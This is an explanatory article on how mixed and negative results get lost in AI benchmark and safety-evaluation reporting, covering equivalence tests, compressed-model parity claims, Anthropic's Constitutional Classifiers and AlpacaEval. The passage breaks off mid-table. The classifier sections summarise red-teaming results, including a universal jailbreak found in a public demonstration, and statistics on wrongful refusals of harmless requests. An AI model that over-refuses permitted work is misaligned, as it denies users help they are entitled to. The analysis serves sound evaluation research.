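# Reporting mixed and negative results on AI benchmarks and safety evaluations

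## What a mixed result is and how it disappears from a paper

Researchers who propose a new method in artificial intelligence usually run the same tests on a system with the method and one without it, then publish the comparison. The results are often mixed. A method may help on one test and make no difference on another, or it may make a model safer but less useful. Medical researchers have studied for decades how inconvenient findings get reported or left out, and researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, have more recently begun to do the same. Both groups are concerned about selective reporting, which means choosing which runs, tests or comparisons to publish after seeing the results. Selective reporting can lead readers to overrate a method even when every published number is correct.

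### The parts of an evaluation paper

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, and the metric is the quantity that rule produces, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right. A score means little on its own, so researchers compare it with the score of a baseline, a simpler or existing method that the new one should beat. Most benchmarks measure skill, but a safety evaluation measures harmful or unwanted behaviour, such as how often a chat model helps with a request it should refuse.

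Take an invented case. A group trains a safeguard into a chat model. It sends 500 randomly drawn harmful requests to the original model, which complies with 60 of them (12%), and another 500 to the safeguarded model, which complies with 30 (6%). The difference is 6 percentage points, but a different draw of requests would have produced a somewhat different figure. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty: it is the range of true values compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. For two proportions p₁ and p₂, each from n independent trials, the usual approximation is

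(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

which here gives a range of 2.5 to 9.5 points. Zero lies outside it, so the luck of the draw is a poor explanation for the gain.

The group may also have set a gate, a threshold chosen in advance that results must meet before researchers continue a study or make a claim, or before a company releases a model. If the gate was "at most 5% compliance", the safeguard fails the gate even though the improvement is real.

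Further tests of the same safeguard could produce any of the following.

| Kind of result | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Findings from one study that do not all point the same way | The model complies with fewer harmful requests but also refuses more harmless ones |
| Negative | A sound test in which the expected benefit did not appear, or the opposite did | The safeguarded model complies with more harmful requests than the original |
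| Null | A negative result whose confidence interval includes zero | In 200 long conversations per model, compliance goes from 20% to 19%, and the interval runs from a 9-point fall to a 7-point rise |
| Invalid | A test that could not have measured what it was for | A software fault left the safeguard switched off |

A null result doesn't prove that two systems perform the same, though people often read it that way. The interval in the table includes both a large benefit and real harm. A claim that the systems perform the same needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin declared in advance. The distinction between negative and invalid results is also easy to abuse. Researchers tend to look for bugs more after a disappointing score than after a pleasing one, so they may find a fault only when the score is disappointing, even though it would invalidate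 a pleasing score too.

### From the experiment log to the citation

A research group's fullest record is its experiment log, which lists every training run and test. The group picks some of these results for the paper's tables, then one or two findings from the tables for the abstract. Many readers stop there, and other researchers often cite the paper for its main finding alone. A raw log is of little use to anyone, so some selection is unavoidable at each step, but it misleads readers when researchers report or omit a test because of its outcome.

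Critics of machine learning have named many of the ways mixed results disappear, and they call them questionable research practices, meaning bad habits that fall short of fraud. The "file drawer" holds the studies that researchers never write up. Training starts from random numbers, so researchers can also repeat a run with many starting values, called seeds, and publish only the result from the luckiest one, the "golden seed". In "benchmark hacking" they choose the easier benchmarks, and in "subset hacking" they cut a benchmark down until their method wins.

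Choosing the test data after seeing the results can make a bad method look good. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), a paper on a standard collection of data for time-series research, demonstrates this with a deliberately silly algorithm called First Quarter Truncation, which throws away the first 25% of every series and compares the rest in the ordinary way. The algorithm beat the baseline on each of 20 datasets from the archive, but it performed badly on the archive as a whole. A reader who saw only those 20 could not have known whether the researchers picked them before or after looking at the results.

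*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) ranked 13 forecasting methods on a shared collection of benchmark datasets, then worked out how each would rank if its supporters could choose the datasets. With four well-chosen datasets, a typical number in that field, 46% of the methods could be presented as the best and 77% as one of the top three. With six datasets, the top-three figure was still 77%. Informer, a neural network, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, yet its supporters could have presented it as the overall winner on a selection of up to five datasets.

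The comparison can also mislead when authors choose a weak competitor as the baseline ("baseline hacking") or tune a strong one less carefully than their own method ("baseline nerfing"). Switching metrics is harder to notice because the benchmark stays the same. A team names a primary outcome, the one measure that will decide whether the study succeeded, finds no effect on it, and leads its paper with another measure that came out well. Or the team reports the weak result only in an appendix, where few people look. Authors can also use spin, which is wording that makes results look more favourable than the data support without any number being false. Spin occurs mostly in the abstract.

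### What the full record shows in medicine

Omitted results are hard to count because outsiders can rarely see a research group's log. Drug trials are an exception. In the United States, companies must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use to support a drug's approval. They must specify the methods and primary outcome beforehand and later submit the results obtained with those methods. The agency's files therefore include trials that were never published in a journal.

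In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared those files with journal articles on 12 antidepressants. They found 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as positive against it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
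| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read the journals would have found 48 positive trials out of 51 (94%), but the FDA judged 38 of 74 (51%) to be positive.

The mixed results are in the "questionable" row, which covers trials with no significant benefit on the primary outcome (no difference larger than chance would readily produce) but significant benefits on several secondary ones, along with some so-called failed studies. None of these 12 trials had a journal article of its own that presented the result as ambiguous. Of the 24 clearly negative trials, three were reported honestly. Another 11 articles presented a negative or questionable trial as positive. Nine of them omitted the non-significant primary outcome, and two placed it after a more favorable result.

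Turner and colleagues also calculated effect sizes using Hedges's g, which is the difference between the average outcomes on drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. Across all 74 trials, the FDA's data gave 0.31, while the journal articles gave 0.41, an inflation of 32%. For single drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%. The FDA's data for the published trials alone gave 0.37, so roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 gap came from leaving out unpublished trials and 0.04 from the way authors reported the published ones. Each drug still beat placebo when all its trials were included.

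The count of 23 unpublished trials includes some that were published only in articles covering several trials at once, which Turner and colleagues set aside. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, a later analysis of the same 74 trials, found that only nine had never appeared in any form. For trials that appeared only in pooled articles, however, those articles gave the individual result on the original question, whether the drug beat placebo, in only 22% of cases.

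A fully published paper can still obscure a nonsignificant result, as Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010) showed in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*. From 616 trial reports published in December 2006, they took the 72 with a clearly identified primary outcome and no significant difference on it. Two readers then checked each article for spin using a standard form. They found it in 37.5% of the abstracts' results sections and 58.3% of their conclusions, and in 29.2% of the main-text results sections and 50.0% of the conclusions. Spin was thus more common where authors interpreted their numbers than where they reported them. Almost a quarter of the abstracts' conclusions discussed only how well the treatment worked. Identifying spin takes judgement and the sample is small, but even the low end of the 95% interval around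 58.3% (46% to 70%) is close to half.

To measure how these losses add up, de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, enlarged Turner's collection to 105 antidepressant trials, of which the FDA had judged 52 negative or questionable. Only 25 of those 52 were published. Ten of the 25 were published as positive because their authors left out or swapped outcomes, and most of the remaining 15 carried some degree of spin. Four articles stated plainly that the drug had not beaten placebo in that trial. Other researchers then cited positive trials about three times as often as negative ones, on average 92 times against 32.

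Reporting was better for more recent drugs. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Companies had reported 7 of 15 non-positive trials (47%) faithfully, compared with 11% for the older drugs, and the inflation of the effect size had halved to 0.05. The most likely cause is that journals and US law had begun to require public registration of trials in the meantime, though lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants may have had a similar effect.

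### Incentives in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers don't usually file a protocol with a regulator before they run an experiment, so nobody can repeat Turner's comparison for their field. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) found another way to make a comparison in one specialty, the use of neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods do. They compared two groups of papers. The first was 76 papers whose authors all claimed to be faster than a standard method or to need less computation, and 80% of these papers mentioned the claim in the abstract. The second was a random sample of 60 papers on a technique that specialists know to be slower than standard methods. Of these, 8% mentioned relative speed in the abstract, and only 12% mentioned it anywhere.

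Of the 76 papers that claimed a win, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline, for example by timing a fast, rough neural network against a slow, highly accurate solver that could have run faster at lower accuracy. When McGreivy and Hakim redid ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard method won seven. They also sampled abstracts from the wider specialty. Of the 232 that mentioned experimental results, 220 reported only positive results, 12 reported a mixture and none reported only negative results. The contrast between 80% and 8% is hard to explain without biased reporting, but McGreivy and Hakim call their findings evidence of it, not proof, and the findings cover only one area of machine learning.

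Honest researchers do this mostly because of what reviewers reward, according to *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024). Reviewers should judge a paper's significance and novelty, but these are hard to gauge, and a higher score on a known benchmark is an easy substitute. A team whose method fails to beat the best existing one expects rejection and drops the project. Other groups, unaware of the failure, then spend money and computing time trying the same thing. Researchers also get little credit for re-running other people's methods, and those who have to publish regularly have reason to avoid risky ideas.

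### The case against publishing every failure

Karl and colleagues argue that reviewers should filter on more than the score. In their view, a negative result merits publication when the experiment was sound, the failure was not predictable and the authors can say something about why it happened. They do not want negative results to become the majority, and they agree that the average paper with a performance gain is likely to matter more than the average paper without one. Readers already have too much to read, with more than 4,000 AI papers a month in 2023 by the paper's own figure. Most ideas fail, many for dull reasons, and a literature that recorded every failure might bury the useful work.

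A flood of negative results is still a long way off. In *Biomedical Studies Published With Negative Results Over the Past Decade*, Varkey, Thomas and Gourna Paleoudis looked at 300 biomedical papers for each year from 2014 to 2024 and found that between two and six a year, at most 2%, had solely negative results.

A related objection is harder to answer. A success shows that a method can work in at least one setting, but a failure may only mean that the researchers tuned the method badly or made a programming error. Karl and colleagues reply that small gains can also come from lucky settings and hand-picked data, so careful experiments are the remedy in both cases. That is true, but a failure still rules out only the versions that somebody tried. Researchers who report a negative result should therefore explain how hard they tried to make the method work, and give some evidence that their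 set-up could have detected a benefit if there was one.

Neither objection is a strong argument against reporting mixed results. The paper will appear anyway, and including the unfavourable benchmark gives readers only one more table row and a clause in the abstract to read.

### Why omission matters more for safety methods

People who rely on an overrated safeguard rarely discover the problem through ordinary use, whereas people who adopt an overrated forecasting method soon see that its forecasts are poor. A filter against harmful requests looks much the same on an ordinary day whether or not it would stop a determined attacker, so the people who depend on it may learn of a gap only when somebody exploits it. Until then, they have little besides the published evaluation to judge it by.

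A safeguard's weakest result may also matter more than its average, because a person who wants to misuse a model can try several approaches and keep whichever works. In the invented case above, the safeguard halved compliance with single requests and had no measurable effect in long conversations. If the paper reports only the first finding, readers will believe that the safeguard halves compliance, when an attacker might get around it by continuing the conversation.

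Inflated results can also affect later decisions. Turner and colleagues worried that doctors would prescribe drugs based on them. Similarly, a company that trusts a safeguard may release a more capable model, or retire an older protection that covered the cases where the new one fails, which could leave its users less safe than before. Some developers will object that publishing a safeguard's failures helps attackers. That is a reason to withhold the exact prompts that got through, but they can still report how often the safeguard failed and against what kind of attack, which anyone deciding whether to rely on it needs to know.

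## Compressed models and a safety classifier: what it takes to claim parity

Probably the most common mixed result is a gain on one measure and "no difference" on another. For example, a company shrinks a model to make it cheaper to run and reports that accuracy has barely moved, or a safety team adds a filter that stops most misuse and reports no significant rise in refusals of harmless requests. Authors usually document the gain well. But "no difference" is a claim of parity, meaning that the two systems perform the same for practical purposes, and it needs its own evidence.

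### Why a non-significant difference is not parity

An ordinary significance test assumes that two systems do not differ unless the data show otherwise, so a small test can easily give a null result even when they do differ. A team that wanted to show that its filter has no side effects could try it on 50 conversations instead of 5,000.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. It starts from the assumption that the difference is too large to ignore, and researchers may claim parity only if the data rule that out. The procedure has four steps:

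1. Before running the evaluation, declare a margin m, the largest difference that still counts as parity.
2. Test the hypothesis that the new system is worse by m or more, allowing a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting it.
3. Test the hypothesis that the new system is better by m or more, with the same 5% risk.
4. Claim parity only if the data reject both hypotheses.

Steps 2 to 4 are equivalent to calculating the 90% confidence interval for the difference and checking whether all of it lies between −m and +m. The level is 90% because each of the two one-sided tests uses a 5% significance level. With a margin of 2 points, an interval from −1.5 to +0.8 supports parity, but one from −3 to +2.5 doesn't.

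Often the only concern is whether a compressed model is worse than the original. A non-inferiority test covers that case by checking whether any loss is smaller than the margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of AI decision models, applies the test at a stricter 2.5% risk, which means that the unfavourable end of the 95% interval must fall short of the margin. The audit counts a split result as an efficiency gain only if the outcome is non-inferior, rather than just "not significantly worse", and the 95% interval for the saving in at least one resource, such as computing time, excludes zero.

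### Small differences can hide large disagreements

A language model consists of billions of stored numbers. Quantization, the most common way to compress one, stores each number less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Developers often release the compressed model with a claim such as "negligible degradation", based on a few benchmarks where its scores differ from the original's by a fraction of a point.

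That difference can be misleading. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on the same 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths. One version was compressed with a method called GPTQ and the other with a rival method called AWQ. The GPTQ version scored 74.28% and the AWQ version 73.70%, a gap of 0.58 points. But 9.12% of the problems were solved only by the GPTQ version and 8.54% only by the AWQ version. The disagreement rate, the share of items that one system gets right and the other gets wrong, was therefore 17.66%, but most of these disagreements cancelled out in the average.

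The disagreement rate also determines how precisely an evaluation can measure the gap. Each problem gets a value of +1 if only the first model solves it, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if both succeed or both fail. The average of these values is the difference in accuracy, Δ, and their variance is p − Δ², where p is the disagreement rate. When Δ is small, the variance is nearly p, and the standard error of the difference over n items is about √(p/n). For a single run of each model with 17.66% disagreement on 1,000 problems, the standard error is 1.33 points, more than twice the gap.

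### How many items a parity claim needs

Rearranging the same quantities gives the number of items that an evaluation needs:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √p / m)²

- n is the number of test items, with both models answering every one.
- 1.645 is the point on the standard normal curve with 5% of the area beyond it, and it sets the 5% risk in each one-sided test.
- 0.842 is the point with 20% beyond it. It allows for bad luck in the draw of items, so that a one-sided test succeeds 80% of the time when the models are equally accurate.
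- p is the disagreement rate, as a proportion.
- m is the margin, also as a proportion, so 2 points is 0.02.

In the example, √0.1766 is 0.420. Multiplying by 2.487 gives 1.045, dividing by 0.02 gives 52.2, and squaring that (without rounding along the way) gives 2,730 items. The evaluation used 1,000, too few to support a claim of parity within 2 points. That does not mean the two versions differ. Singh's 95% interval for the gap, from five runs of each method, is −2.24 to +1.34 points, and the paper gives no 90% interval or equivalence verdict for this comparison.

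When two models are truly equal, the formula gives an 80% chance of passing each one-sided test but only a 60% chance of passing both, because sampling error in either direction can fail one of them. Singh describes the 80% as the chance of certifying the models, which requires passing both tests. For an 80% chance overall, 1.282 should replace 0.842, which raises every required sample size by about 39% and brings the example to roughly 3,780 items. Both versions of the formula also assume that the true difference is zero. If the models really were 0.58 points apart, only 1.42 points would remain before the margin, and even the original formula would require about 5,400 items.

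Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, a compressed model and its original typically disagree on 14.0% of questions. By Singh's formula, a 3-point margin then needs 962 questions, a 2-point margin 2,164 and a 1-point margin 8,656. These figures assume the two models' answers are paired by question. Treating the two runs as independent samples would raise the requirement for the 2-point margin to 7,727. A benchmark's difficulty does not reliably predict how many questions are needed. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is harder than MMLU but needs only 749 for a 2-point margin, because compression changes the outcome on just 4.8% of its questions.

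### The public record on compressed models

To see how common this cancellation is, Singh collected published item-by-item results for 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, with models ranging from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The median disagreement rate was 12.0%, about five times the median change in accuracy of 2.2 points. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these they got different items right. In the most extreme case, 17.17% of the questions went from right to wrong and the same share went from wrong to right, so a developer could truthfully have reported no change in accuracy when about a third of the outcomes had changed. That comparison had only 198 questions, and exact ties are more likely to occur by chance on small tests.

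For every comparison, Singh ran an ordinary significance test and an equivalence test with a 2-point margin. The published totals imply the following breakdown.

| | Parity within 2 points | Parity not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Significant difference | 11 | 379 |
| No significant difference | 110 | 1,207 |

Of the 1,317 comparisons with no significant difference, only 110 (8%) supported parity at this margin. For the other 1,207, the evaluation was too small to establish parity or rule it out. This is partly because many comparisons cover a single subject within a larger benchmark and so have few questions. Pooling the subjects would resolve more of them.

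A difference can be real and still too small to matter, so the 11 comparisons in the top left cell are not contradictory. In *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, twelve models performed equivalently in the two languages within a margin of 10 points, but four of them still showed a statistically detectable gap, of at most 4.8 points. Reporting only the equivalence test would have hidden this consistent gap, and a paper with only the significance test would have described the four models' performance in the two languages as unequal.

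Compression has improved. In an archive of community-made compressed versions of models from 2023, the median disagreement rate was 13.7% and the median change in accuracy was 2.6 points. In more recent releases from one vendor, the figures were 4.8% and 0.9 points. The ratio of disagreement to change in accuracy was 5.2 in both groups, so changes in accuracy understate changes in behaviour about as much as before.

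The problem is worse when people choose between two compressed models, which tend to be closer to each other in accuracy than either is to the original. GPTQ and AWQ both use a small sample of text to decide how to round a model's numbers. Singh drew that sample five times, gave both methods the same texts each time, and compared them on four models and two benchmarks. In five of the eight combinations, the better method depended on the draw, which met the threshold of three that Singh had set in advance. In those five, a team that made only one draw could honestly have reported either method as better. The Qwen example above is the most extreme of the eight. Its disagreement is about 30 times the gap, while the median is 12.7 times.

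### An audit of 16 parity claims

Singh then checked whether published claims met any such standard. Following rules fixed beforehand, Singh searched papers on compression methods, official model descriptions and software vendors' documentation, and found 17 claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, or nearly so. One turned out not to meet the inclusion rule. None of the remaining 16 had a margin declared in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a number calculated from the results. None came with item-by-item outputs for the tasks it was about, although three of the sources released such outputs for other tasks.

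Five of the 16 claims came with too little usable information to check numerically. For two of the most cited, the main evidence was a chart with no readable numbers. Singh tested the other 11 against a 2-point margin, and ten had enough items. The exception was the paper that introduced GPTQ, which had 1,838 items but needed 2,010. It would have had enough if the disagreement rate had been slightly lower. So the evaluations were mostly large enough, but the papers didn't state a margin or provide the data needed to test it. The result for the ten is a little less secure than it looks because it relies on the lenient formula, and some of them might fall short if the requirements were 39% higher.

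The audit is itself an example of reporting a result that got weaker. A first pass found one claim below the requirement. Under a different reading of the rules, the count rose to five and then fell to four, which Singh published. Ten days later Singh concluded that this reading was wrong, because it treated differences that authors had observed as margins they had chosen. The count went back to one. The paper reports the whole sequence, although four would have been a more striking result.

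Singh worked alone, so no second person checked the coding. Two separate language-model sessions extracted the details of each claim, and Singh settled the differences between them. The 1,707 comparisons are whatever people happened to publish, so they are a poor basis for conclusions about compression in general or about what causes disagreement. No audited source reported a disagreement rate, so Singh estimated each one from similar comparisons in the collection. The method works only for answers marked right or wrong, which excludes graded scores and judges' ratings, including the win rates of chat models. Singh calls none of the 16 claims false. Several are probably correct, but readers cannot verify them from the released material.

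### Five lines for a parity claim

Singh proposes that anyone who claims parity should do five things:

1. Declare a margin.
2. Run the paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report the disagreement rate beside the net difference.
4. State how many items the evaluation used and how many it needed.
5. Release the item-by-item outputs.

For the Qwen example, the report would give a 2-point margin, the interval for the gap, a difference of 0.58 points with 17.66% disagreement, a sample of 1,000 items where 2,730 were required, and a link to the files. The researchers already have the data for all of this except the margin.

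The fifth line requires only a few megabytes of storage for a benchmark of a few thousand items, but authors have to plan for it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when extended reasoning fails in language models, shows the effect of not planning. It had results on 5,000 items for each of two conditions, but no record of which result in one condition matched which in the other. It therefore had to run its equivalence test on three run averages per condition, and it acknowledges that a paired test on the items would have been stronger.

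The five lines also assume that the scoring stays the same. In a side experiment, Singh rescored the same model outputs, changing only the rule for extracting the final answer. Reported accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, a larger shift than any effect of compression in the study.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Safety research produces the same kind of split result, with harmless requests in place of benchmark questions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed a safeguard called Constitutional Classifiers, in which two extra language models monitor a conversation. One checks the user's messages, the other checks Claude's replies, and either can block the exchange. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

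Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested two versions of their safety classifiers. Outsiders spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, and none found one method that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product. The team then built a more permissive version and tested it automatically. Misuse attempts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. Running costs rose by 23.7%, and refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. The abstract distinguishes the "early" system from the "enhanced" one, but a hurried reader could easily credit one system with both the 3,000 hours of resistance and the small rise in refusals.

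The abstract gives the 0.38-point increase without mentioning significance. Anthropic's public announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), adds that the increase "was not statistically significant in a random sample of 5,000 conversations". Anthropic was open about the number and the sample size, and it later updated the announcement with an unfavourable result from a week-long public demonstration, in which one participant found a method that worked on all eight test questions. But the remark about significance could lead readers to treat the increase as zero, which the data do not support.

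An increase of 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations is a net change of 19 conversations. Its uncertainty depends on how often the two systems disagree, as it does for compressed models. Anthropic calculated error bars from each system's refusal rate separately, but both systems handled the same conversations, so a paired comparison would have been more precise. If the classifiers judged the same replies that Claude gave without them, they could add refusals but not remove them. All 19 changes would then go in one direction, which would happen by chance about once in 260,000 times, so the increase would be highly significant. If Claude instead wrote new replies for each test, random variation would cause some changes in both directions, and the increase would no longer be significant once about 90 conversations had changed.

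The smallest margin the data support is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval. The table gives this margin under four assumptions, using the normal approximation.

| Assumption | 90% interval for the increase, in points | Smallest margin supported |
|---|---|---|
| 19 conversations changed, all to refusals | 0.24 to 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 99 changed: 59 to refusals, 40 away from them | 0.05 to 0.71 | 0.71 |
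| Unpaired analysis, 2% refused without classifiers | −0.10 to 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Unpaired analysis, 5% refused without classifiers | −0.35 to 1.11 | 1.11 |

The sample therefore supports parity to within a margin of between half a point and a little over one point. That is useful and fairly reassuring, but it does not rule out an increase in refusals. On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, a 0.38-point increase would mean 3,800 extra refusals daily.

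When Sharma and colleagues adjusted how strict the classifiers should be, they allowed at most 0.5 points of additional wrongful refusals on a public collection of chatbot conversations. If they had also declared that figure as the margin for their test on Claude's traffic, the result would have narrowly missed it even under the most favourable assumption in the table.

The average also covers very different groups of users. When the same paper tested the classifiers on harmless chemistry questions, they wrongly blocked 1.50% of MMLU questions and 26.05% of the much more advanced GPQA questions. Such errors are unsurprising because the safeguard targets chemical weapons, but a chemist deciding whether to use the system would learn little from the 0.38 figure.

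### What the 2026 successor reported

The 2025 abstract cited the 0.38% increase in refusals as evidence that the classifiers "maintain deployment viability". In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the refusal rate and computing requirements had "limited the deployment viability" of that system. Anthropic's accompanying post, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, lists the increase as a trade-off that added to users' frustration. The later description is better, and readers could have reached it a year earlier if the original announcement had given an interval for the increase.

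In a trial alongside the real service, the new system flagged 0.05% of a month's traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original. A month of traffic is a much better basis than 5,000 conversations, in which a rate of 0.05% would produce two or three refusals. But the comparison mixes different quantities, because the original's 0.38 was an increase over an unguarded model in 2025, while the 0.05 is the share of conversations that a different system flagged in a different model's traffic. Cunningham and colleagues also give figures for a rebuilt version of the older design and for two intermediate designs.

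| System | Refusals on production traffic | Computing cost relative to the older design |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 100% |
| First intermediate design | 0.038% | 150% |
| Second intermediate design | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Refusals fell by about a third compared with the rebuilt version. The final system refuses more than either intermediate design but needs far less compute. This compromise is sensible, though the 87% figure obscures it.

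The safety comparison has a similar weakness. Cunningham and colleagues report the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities for the final system, based on one found in about 198,000 attempts. Attackers found five in 569,000 attempts on the second intermediate design. At that rate, they would find 1.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one is weak evidence that the final system is safer.

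### Where a margin should come from

Critics can reasonably object that the choice of margin is arbitrary. A team with disappointing results would like a wide one, and even careful authors often choose a margin for reasons that have little to do with how much a difference would matter in practice. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* explains that its 2-point margin is the smallest that a test of 2,000 items could resolve, but a loss of 2 points might still have serious consequences. *The Deterministic Horizon* acknowledges that its 5-point margin was the same size as the effect it was trying to rule out, so an effect close to that size could be present even though the result passed the test.

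Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for engineering students, advises researchers to declare the margin first and derive it from something outside the statistics, such as a service target, an energy budget or the known noise of the measurement. For refusals, a company could base the margin on how many additional wrongful refusals it can tolerate. If it has a million harmless conversations a day and can tolerate 2,000 more wrongful refusals, its margin is 0.2 percentage points. Under the most favourable assumption about Anthropic's data, the whole interval of 0.24 to 0.52 lies above that margin, so the classifiers would fail. If the company could tolerate 10,000, its margin would be 1 point and the classifiers would pass on the same data. Declaring the margin lets readers see how many wrongful refusals a company considers acceptable, and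 where companies disagree about this.

Researchers who cannot justify any particular margin can report the smallest one their data support. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, did this for a negative result that matters for safety because some methods of overseeing AI rely on models' self-reports. Ferrara altered the internal computation of eight publicly downloadable models and asked each whether anything had changed. The score was the probability that a model's answers would make an altered run look more "changed" than an unaltered one, so guessing gives 50%. Over 11,216 paired trials, the models scored 50.07%. Ferrara reported that any advantage over guessing was smaller than 0.15 percentage points, rather than reporting only "no significant difference from chance".

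To check that the test could have detected the ability, Ferrara trained one model specifically to report such changes, and that model scored close to 100% in the same set-up. Another model was an exception to the paper's negative result. It always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its confidence in that answer distinguished altered from unaltered runs with a score of 64.7%.

A bound of this kind needs no margin chosen in advance, because the end of a valid confidence interval keeps its stated error rate wherever it falls. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) extends the theory with a curve that gives the supported margin at each error rate, so readers need not accept the customary 5%. Authors cannot look at the interval, pick a margin slightly wider than it, and present the result as a passed test. They can use a late margin if they disclose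 that they chose it after seeing the results. In *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), a study of unsafe actions by AI models that use software tools, a reviewer suggested a 7-point margin after the outcomes were known, and the team reported the resulting analysis as exploratory.

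## AlpacaEval: when win rates and average scores disagree

Open-ended requests, such as for a poem or advice on a difficult letter, have no answer key, so researchers usually compare chat models on them by showing a judge two answers and asking which is better. They report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers one system's answer. Alternatively, the judge scores each answer separately and the researchers report the mean. The two measures can favour different systems on the same data, so a paper that reports only one may leave out half of a mixed result.

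### How AlpacaEval works

Researchers at Stanford University released AlpacaEval in 2023 as a quick, cheap test of chat models, with a language model as the judge. A run of the current version, AlpacaEval 2.0, has four steps:

1. The tested model answers a fixed set of 805 instructions, which come from five older collections.
2. The software pairs each answer with one that a reference model gave to the same instruction. The reference is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from November 2023.
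3. The judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, sees both answers in random order and outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better.
4. The software averages the 805 probabilities to get the win rate.

The reference model's win rate against itself is 50% by definition. A run costs less than $10 and takes under three minutes, according to AlpacaEval's documentation. The first version's judge agreed with the majority of human annotators 69.2% of the time, slightly more often than a single annotator agreed with the others (65.7%). According to the documentation, these annotators often cared more about style than accuracy, and developers should not use the benchmark to decide whether to release a model, partly because it does not measure the harm the model could cause.

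### Eight small wins and two large losses

Suppose a judge scores a new system and an old one on ten prompts. The new system wins eight by 1 point each and loses the other two by 6 points each. Its win rate is 80%, but its mean difference is (8 × 1 − 2 × 6) / 10 = −0.4 points. The win rate measures only how often the new system is better, while the mean also depends on the size of each difference.

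With only ten prompts, neither result would be statistically clear. If the same proportions held over 1,000 prompts, the 95% interval would be about 77.5% to 82.5% for the win rate and −0.57 to −0.23 for the mean. The new system would be better on most prompts but worse on average, and collecting more data would not make the two measures agree.

Some benchmarks give partial credit based on the size of a win. In *Before the Action* (2026), which tests how well models propose scientific hypotheses, the judge chooses among five verdicts worth 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, from a decisive win to a decisive loss. Eight slight wins and two decisive losses would score 60% on this scale, compared with a win rate of 80%. The score is still above half because a decisive loss counts only twice as much as a slight win, while the large losses in the example are six times the size of the small wins.

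A win rate can also look decisive when the scores barely differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good answers by choosing a winner and by scoring each answer separately. The average score gap was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other on a 10-point scale, and neither judge's scores favoured one side significantly. Both judges still picked winners, but their picks sometimes changed when Yagubyan repeated the comparison.

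### Ties, opponents and weights

Researchers also disagree about how to count ties. If a system has 30 wins, 20 losses and 50 ties, its win rate depends on the rule.

| Treatment of ties | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Half a win each | 55% |
| No credit, but included in the total | 30% |
| Left out | 60% |

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the first rule. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) uses the second, under which a model with a 30% win rate beats an opponent with 20%. It also discards comparisons in which the judge's verdict changed when the order of the two answers was swapped.

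A tie may also mean that both answers were bad, and a win rate doesn't distinguish these ties from others. Two models would tie if both helped with a dangerous request or if both refused. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) describes a separate "both bad" option on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models.

The choice of opponent matters too. In this invented example, three systems have the same mean score.

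| System | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

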